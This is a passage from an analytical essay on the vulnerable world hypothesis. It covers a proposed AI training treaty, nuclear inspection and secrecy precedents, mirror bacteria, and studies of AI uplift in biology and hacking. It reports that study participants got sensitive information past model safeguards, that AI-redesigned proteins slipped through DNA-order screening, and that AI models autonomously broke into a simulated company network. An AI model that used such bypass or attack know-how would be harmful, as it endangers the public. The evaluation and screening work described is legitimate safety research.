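At the sixfold rate, it would take less than three years before anyone could, without approval or monitoring, train a model that the treaty now barely allows. The limit on chips would not prevent this. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about 13 hours to do 7.7 × 10²⁰.

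The limits have already become looser in practice. When Scher and colleagues proposed them in November 2025, they estimated that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model then close to the frontier, had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After a year of sixfold gains in training efficiency, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 6 × 10²⁴ at the time, so developers could probably now train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the limit.

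The sixfold rate might not continue under a treaty, because it comes from an industry that runs ever larger experiments, which the treaty would stop. Ho and colleagues also reduce each model's abilities to a single number, although they acknowledge that models have different strengths.

Scher and colleagues know about this problem. The treaty would let governments change the limits, but governments that kept lowering them would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be morally undesirable anyway. They therefore propose to ban research that makes training more efficient, along with other work that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification.

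Merely slowing the research would not help for long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, gives a formula for how long developers take to reach a given level of capability when they put a smaller share of their growing resources into research. The formula implies that the delay has an upper limit. If the cut made progress ten times slower at any given date and level of capability, but the effect of growing resources increased at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, no milestone would be delayed by more than about 4.6 years.

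A research ban requires governments to watch people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. They suggest that governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, while inspectors checked that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This surveillance would be much narrower than a Panopticon, but it might not catch a sudden advance. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They also admit that an entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that the treaty would fail to control it.

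Some advocates of an AI treaty want governments to act before anybody trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be more invasive. For the same reason, a treaty that came too late would be much harder to end.

The draft treaty would last only until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that before ending it, governments might require a research field with years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and agreement among experts that the methods would work for superintelligence. Governments might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power.

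The treaty is therefore meant to be temporary, but like international nuclear inspection, it has no fixed end date. Other possible conditions for lifting the restrictions are strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and a globally monitored project to develop it. If governments adopted these measures, the ban on superintelligence could end while much of the monitoring continued.

Scher and colleagues also accept that the treaty might fail before anyone meets its conditions, because a country outside it, or a secret project inside it, might build superintelligence first. If the chance of this were 1 per cent a year, the treaty would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. Those years would be very valuable if researchers used them to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Otherwise, the world would face much the same danger at the end, probably with cheaper chips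 and more people able to use them.

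## The historical record: inspections, suppressed knowledge and would-be mass killers

Nuclear inspection is the nearest precedent for the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. It has run for more than half a century, and governments settled for it only after a much more ambitious plan failed.

### A world authority for atomic energy

On 28 November 1945, less than four months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could survive or would inevitably destroy itself. He correctly predicted that scientists would learn to use atomic bombs to set off far more powerful hydrogen bombs, and he called for serious cooperation with the Soviet Union to prevent war. Within a year he was arguing for an international government with a monopoly of major weapons. He also wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union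 to accept international control, if necessary by threatening war, as he confirmed in a 1959 BBC interview. For a few years, Russell wanted a dominant superpower to try to stabilize the world, whereas Bostrom says only that one could do so in theory.

The American government's first detailed proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. It was named after Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency and led the consultants who wrote it. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The consultants decided that letting each country develop its own atomic energy, with inspectors checking that nobody made bombs, would fail. Power stations and bombs need much the same mines, plants and skills, so inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with equipment it was entitled to own.

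The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could do the less dangerous work under licence. Inspectors would have to search for secret mines and plants, but they would not have to judge anyone's intentions, because a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert other countries without gaining a monopoly. Bostrom's Panopticon includes no equivalent arrangement for biology.

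Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

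Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign inspectors while the Americans still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed without being able to check whether anyone else was building a bomb, and Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

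Historians disagree about whether either government was ever ready to compromise. The failure still counts against the hope that a sufficiently frightening weapon will produce global governance, because it came soon after two cities had been destroyed, when only one country had the bomb and its government was offering, at least on paper, to hand the technology over.

### Inspection with no end date

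Governments eventually accepted an arrangement close to the one the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons keep their own reactors and enrichment plants and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting material to bombs. Inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. Agency staff call these checks safeguards.

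The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and it sets no condition for ending inspections. This is partly because people will not forget how to build a bomb, and because plutonium-239, which is used in weapons, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Safeguards contain the vulnerability without removing it, so they have to keep working for as long as the material and the knowledge exist.

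In the early 2020s the International Atomic Energy Agency was applying safeguards in nearly 190 states, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, on a regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year. That is about two euro cents for each person on Earth, several thousand times less than the $140 a head in Bostrom's estimate for the Panopticon. Inspections cost so little because inspectors follow a scarce material through a limited number of buildings and can ignore what nearly everyone is doing.

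The failures have mostly happened outside those buildings. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty in apparently good standing, had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. Libya admitted to a secret programme in 2003. Inspectors did notice in 1992 that North Korea's plutonium accounts did not add up, but they couldn't make the country comply. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the five states whose weapons the treaty recognizes don't have to open their arsenals to inspection.

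The agency responded to the Iraqi case with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of over 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a stockpile they had tracked for years.

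Even at a fully open site, measurements are imprecise. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes a year, so a 1 per cent accounting error would amount to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Accounting alone could miss a diversion of that size, though cameras and seals make one much harder to carry out.

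Still, nuclear weapons have spread far less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Inspections explain only part of this, since alliances, American pressure and the expense of building a bomb also kept the number down.

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 residents, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that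 it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators.

States have therefore agreed to intrusive control where the danger depends on something rare and bulky, and where the most powerful states could exempt themselves. Bostrom's proposal requires an agreement that covers every state and, for the worst Type-1 cases, nearly every person. Controlling a pathogen that five people could make would be much more like the Sverdlovsk case than the Rokkasho one.

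### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

In Bostrom's easy-nukes story, secrecy fails almost at once. The real Leo Szilard had more success with secrecy, but too late to achieve his main purpose. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The idea had little practical importance until German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms could split. If the splitting released enough neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible.

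Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris in February 1939, asking him to consider withholding results on this question. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, disliked the idea but went along with his colleagues for a while. Joliot-Curie's group refused, which was enough to defeat the scheme. It published in March, turned down a further appeal, and in April published an estimate that each splitting atom released three or four neutrons. Within days, physicists in Germany had written to their government about a possible explosive.

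By the summer of 1940 France had fallen and American physicists were more willing to cooperate. A committee under Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send it sensitive papers, and authors agreed to delay publication until after the war. Fermi, at Szilard's urging, kept back his finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists measured less pure graphite, got discouraging results and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians argue about how much this slowed the German project, which also had far less money and official support than the American one.

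Withholding research also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Soviet spies later obtained detailed designs, but Bostrom cites an estimate that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb only a year or two later without them.

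### The bacteria nobody has made

Since December 2024 biologists have been trying to stop a dangerous invention, mirror bacteria, decades before anyone can make it, which Szilard could not do. Proteins, DNA and most of life's other large molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

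Some of the people who raised the alarm about mirror bacteria had earlier wanted to build them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 workshop at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended mirror bacteria to the US National Science Foundation as an exciting project to fund. No immunologist attended. Some researchers shared a three-million-dollar grant from the foundation, which was for designing and safely deploying mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

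Kevin Esvelt, an MIT researcher known for his work on gene drives, which spread engineered traits through wild populations, began studying the risk from mirror cells around 2019 with money from a philanthropic foundation. In 2022 he took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists, who could not reassure him either. A larger group then spent months trying and failing to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

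In December 2024, scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, counts 38 of them. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Unlike Szilard, who had to ask for silence without widely explaining why, they described the danger publicly. They judged that openness was an acceptable risk because creating mirror organisms would still take years of work.

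By late 2026 researchers were still heeding the appeal. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be working on a mirror organism. In November *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimated that one might be created in 10 to 30 years. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe. These measures are not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments might prepare the way for stronger government action.

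Scientists agree less about the ban as it gets closer to their own work. Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant, would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the structures that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. The Chinese biologist Ting Zhu wants to develop them because they might produce useful drugs, and he thinks a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Japanese meeting at which most researchers resisted red lines that might include their own research. The majority saw no problem with creating mirror cells fragile enough to control.

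Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, doubt that such control would last. Engineers could make the cells depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone else could later remove that dependence. They also cite a study of about 70 human-caused exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. An escaped ordinary germ is usually manageable, but a mirror bacterium that established itself outdoors might be impossible to remove.

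The sceptics reasonably complain that nobody can test the worst predictions without making the organism. Some point out that immune systems already recognize certain sugars in both mirror forms. A theoretical physicist at the Japanese meeting guessed that a single escaped mirror organism would almost certainly die.

If the warning is right, the episode supports Ćirković's hope that people can identify a black ball while it is still in the urn. It also shows how easily they could have missed it. Chemists briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, and the field took little notice for most of the next 30 years. Restraint has also required little sacrifice so far, because nobody can yet build what the warning describes and no government thinks a rival is about to. The Japanese participants discussed the ban on human cloning as a rare international ban that has held, and cloning likewise offered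 limited benefits to set against the objections.

### A request to stop breaking codes

Restraint has greater disadvantages when several organizations are already making the discovery. In December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

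The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and had told the government. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. Their statement did not mention a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

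The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked for a pause, that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied, and that officials feared China might steal the work. Two days later, the NSA said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Exactly what the agency asked for is therefore still in dispute.

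VandeHei says the secret held for months, a better result than Szilard achieved in 1939. But two companies had found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei names Google as a third that was making progress, so a fourth discoverer would not be surprising. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had openly described two lesser attacks that threatened no system in use. Anthropic was more secretive when the stakes were higher, and outsiders had to rely on its judgement about which findings to withhold.

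Delay is useful here because a defence exists. Newer encryption standards rest on different mathematics, and the two companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, keeping the secret will protect little except old messages that somebody has already intercepted. Secrecy about a bomb or a mirror bacterium has no comparable end date.

### Two groups that tried

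Warnings about a weapon can also draw would-be attackers to it. In a 1999 memo, which a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make.

Al-Qaeda's efforts to acquire nuclear and biological weapons did not get far. In the early 1990s its members tried to buy uranium in Sudan and were apparently swindled. Osama bin Laden met Pakistani nuclear scientists in 2001, and a trained biologist worked on anthrax for the group in Afghanistan, but the American-led invasion that autumn ended the programme before it produced a weapon. The group killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 with hijacked airliners. In 2002 its spokesman claimed a right to kill four million Americans, which is one three-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold.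 Al-Qaeda wanted to change who ruled the Middle East, and it could not have done that by destroying the world.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, comes closer to the apocalyptic residual. Asahara predicted a war that would end the existing world and came to believe his followers should hasten it. The movement was wealthy, had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia, and included trained scientists. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but is not known to have killed anyone with them. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands.

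Aum's members fell short for ordinary reasons. Asahara was in a hurry and gave jobs to people he trusted, who were often not the best qualified. Secrecy kept them from asking outsiders for help. This fits Brewer's view that people who want destruction for its own sake tend to be less competent, although Aum had more money and scientists than most such groups could get.

The Japanese police had ample reason to investigate Aum Shinrikyo without surveillance of the whole population. Neighbours had complained about the group for years, and by the end of 1994 investigators had found traces linked to nerve gas near one of its compounds. The police moved slowly, partly because they were reluctant to interfere with a religious organization, and did not raid the group until two days after its attack on the Tokyo subway.

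### How many people are willing?

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. A search covering 1970 to 2019 found only 33 that used biological agents, which together killed nine people. Five of those died in the American anthrax letter attacks of 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the letters. He had skills that Aum and al-Qaeda lacked, but seems not to have wanted to kill on the scale they sought.

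These numbers favour Deutsch's guess of about 80 seriously dangerous people over Bostrom's 8,000, but only weakly. The database records attacks, so it omits anyone who would like to kill everyone but doesn't know how.

A better test would look at people who already have an easy way to kill many others, such as airline pilots. Since 1990, investigators in at least one country have blamed a pilot's deliberate act for about five airliner crashes, including the Germanwings crash that killed 150 people in 2015, though some of these findings are contested. If the world had an average of 200,000 airline pilots over those 35 years, that is one such act per 1.4 million pilot-years. At the same rate, six billion adults with equally easy means would commit more than 4,000 such acts a year.

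This figure is very rough, and it is not an estimate of the apocalyptic residual. The pilots seem mainly to have wanted to die, and nothing suggests that they would have chosen to end civilization. Airlines also screen pilots, which should make them safer than average. But the comparison shows why the rarity of successful mass killers is poor evidence that willing ones are rare. With Bostrom's easy nukes, a suicidal person who did not care who else died could be as dangerous as a member of Aum.

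### A record that only survivors can read

No civilization has yet drawn a black ball, so all this evidence comes from inventions that were hard to use, limited in their effects, or never built. The record is short even for familiar dangers. If the chance of devastation had been 3.6 per cent in every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 5 per cent chance of getting through those 81 years. By the usual 5 per cent statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only annual risks above about 3.6 per cent, and at that rate civilization would last 28 years on average.

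Survival also biases the record. If humanity had died out in 1962, nobody would be around to count the Cuban missile crisis as a failure. People who look back will always find that their species has survived, whether the danger was small or they were lucky, so their survival is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than it seems.

The bias is weaker for the vulnerable world hypothesis itself than for its existential version, because a disaster could meet Bostrom's threshold and still leave up to 85 per cent of people alive to record it. The absence of such a disaster since 1945 is therefore some evidence that the technologies of those years, in the hands of the people who had them, were not devastating by default. It does not show what would have happened if Asahara's scientists had needed only glass, metal and a battery to build a nuclear weapon.

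## Controlled tests: whether mass harm is becoming easier for small groups

Aum Shinrikyo's scientists could not ask outsiders for help without giving themselves away, but a secretive group today could ask an AI model. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether AI makes dangerous work easier. Their results bear on whether the world is close to a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups could devastate civilization.

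### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The first trials tested planning and found little benefit from language models. In January 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reported that teams planning an imaginary biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. That same month, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The models used in these trials are now long out of date. The few experiments that put people in a laboratory had ten participants or fewer.

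Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions. Their tasks were modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used a harmless one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

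The main test was whether people could complete three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have given the AI group the higher success rate.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6.

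The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their result is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

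Five people in the trial succeeded without AI. If 6 per cent of complete beginners could make a real weapon in eight weeks, about five of the 80 dangerous people in Deutsch's guess could do so. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project, so whether ordinary people could do the whole job depends heavily on parts the trial left out.

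### The same question at a computer

AI made far more difference in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and working without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI.

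Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts without AI had also tried four of the question sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. This comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so people with more practice might have gained more. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

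This study has weaknesses too. The participants knew whether they were supposed to have AI, which might have affected their effort, and the researchers assigned the smaller group's tasks by strict alternation instead of at random. Still, these weaknesses can't easily explain a fourfold difference. Both studies used models from about the same period, so the gap between their results probably comes mainly from the difference in tasks. A model can supply much of the answer to a written question, but a beginner still has to keep cells alive by hand.

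Neither study shows what AI can do for beginners now. Both used models that are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They mention specialized biology models that make fewer errors, and software that could connect a model to automated laboratory equipment. Automation would matter especially, because it could replace some of the manual skill their participants lacked.

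### Whether DNA companies would notice

Someone who has designed a dangerous protein on a computer still needs DNA that encodes it. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI design software could weaken this check because it can rewrite much of a protein's sequence in a way that might preserve its function.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used freely available software to design altered versions of harmful proteins, then ran the sequences through the companies' screening programs. Thousands of the altered versions got through, and some of the programs could not catch such sequences reliably. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on co-author Eric Horvitz's website, four commercial DNA companies took part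 in the tests and helped develop the fixes.

The programs improved a great deal after their developers updated them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the researchers' other account of the work, gives an average detection rate of 97 per cent for the altered proteins that seemed most likely to keep working. The researchers identified these proteins by computer prediction, so they may have counted some harmless ones and left out some harmful ones.

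A 3 per cent miss rate is over 2,000 times the rate that civilization could tolerate if 8,000 people a year each attempted an attack that would be fatal if it succeeded. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because a missed order supplies only one ingredient, which the buyer would still have to turn into a weapon. Also, many harmful proteins are toxins, which do not spread from person to person as a virus does. An attacker would have to deliver the toxin to each victim, so killing 1.2 billion people would be far harder than with a virus.

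The updated programs still start from a list of proteins already known to be dangerous, which cannot include the unforeseen dangers that Bostrom imagines being drawn from his urn. When the study came out, the Science Media Centre published a comment from one scientist, who said that a significant future challenge would be predicting new harmful proteins that somebody might create by design or by accident.

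### Breaking into a simulated company

AI models have come much further in computer security, where no step has to be done by hand. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

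AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike the earlier network, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

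Each model received only a goal, to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

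GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which by the usual 5 per cent standard rules out a true success rate below about 78 per cent in this setting. The models also did original research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. They formed ideas about how the systems might fail, tested those ideas and built their own tools.

It is less clear what would happen on a real network. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. It was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the machines lacked updates issued from September onwards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. On the other hand, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network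 on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks more money, better supporting software or a skilled human partner could improve them.

Other tests suggest that the absence of security staff matters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular measured the model's skills separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent at finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52 per cent at evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra could defeat strong protections in at least some conditions, though the two organizations may define "hardened" differently.

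AISI also ran its test with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards off. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals would stop many casual attackers, but not someone who stole the model or used a later one of similar ability without safeguards.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

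Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it first released the model only to selected organizations, to let them secure their own software. Sceptics suspected that the model's abilities were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review from June, distinguishes finding a weakness in software from working out how to use it in an attack, two skills that people often confuse.

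Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a clear jump in the second skill. It combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious weaknesses reported was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, and part of the rise may have come from people searching more. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch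 AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging which ones were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

For the vulnerable world hypothesis, how much damage people could do with a capability matters more than whether it arrives seven months early, because it would have arrived anyway. Seven months of extra progress is still important to someone who has to repair software before attackers reach it.

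### From a successful test to a catastrophe

Building a weapon takes many steps, and most of the biology tests examine only some of them. If a project has six steps and a group has an independent 30 per cent chance of completing each, it would finish about one time in 1,400. If AI multiplied the chance at every step by 1.42, the figure from the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues, the group would finish about one time in 170. That is eight times as often, though the group would still nearly always fail. Real steps are not independent, and people can try again after a failure, so these numbers only illustrate how a modest benefit at each step can compound into a large one.

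Computer attacks have a different limit, which is that people can usually repair the damage. At $168 each, breaking into 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million, which many criminal groups could afford. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread around the world and destroyed data on the computers it reached. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and did so in ten days. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. That was roughly 0.01 per cent of world GDP that year, and Bostrom's economic threshold is thousands of times higher.

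A cyberattack could come closer to that threshold if it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace, or if it cut off power, water and food in so many places that repair crews could not keep up. Manheim warns about hidden shared dependencies, and a single weakness in widely used software could affect many systems at once. None of these tests measured whether models could cause that kind of damage, and AISI's models only had to obtain an administrator's credentials.

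### What result would count

OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity risk, "Critical", and AISI considers its own results to support that rating. One of the criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. A technology could easily meet that criterion without being a black ball, because the attack need not do lasting damage.

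In biology, the most direct evidence of a Type-1 black ball would be a trial in which small groups without special training obtained the materials themselves, under existing controls, and completed a whole project using a harmless substitute. There would also need to be good reason to think the real weapon would kill on a vast scale before anyone could produce a defence. Suppose five-person groups succeeded 5 per cent of the time. If Deutsch's 80 dangerous people formed 16 such groups, and each tried once, the chance of at least one success would be 56 per cent.

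A trial in which every group failed would be much less informative. With 75 groups, it would rule out only success rates above about 4 per cent, and at that rate the 16 dangerous groups would still have nearly an even chance of producing a catastrophe. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, each group's success rate would have to be under about 0.06 per cent. Showing this directly would take nearly 4,800 groups, all of which failed. Nobody is likely to run a trial that large, so it is much easier to detect a black ball with tests of this kind than to rule one out.

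Better evidence against a black ball would be an obstacle that advice cannot remove, such as the scarcity of plutonium for nuclear weapons, or a defence that works against any attacker. In computer security, AISI could test its models against defenders with equally good AI. If the defenders regularly expelled the intruders or restored essential services within days, that would be strong evidence against a cyber black ball. It would be evidence for one if attackers could repeatedly disable many essential services and even well-prepared defenders could not restore them.

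### Whether defenders gain as much

Models that find software weaknesses for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was allowing people to find and fix weaknesses "faster than ever". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. A developer can also give defenders a head start by giving them a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

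Horne nevertheless warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented rise in incidents. His colleague Dave Chismon argued in September that AI would benefit attackers more, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. A company, for example, has to avoid breaking its own systems, a constraint attackers don't share. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate at the time, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

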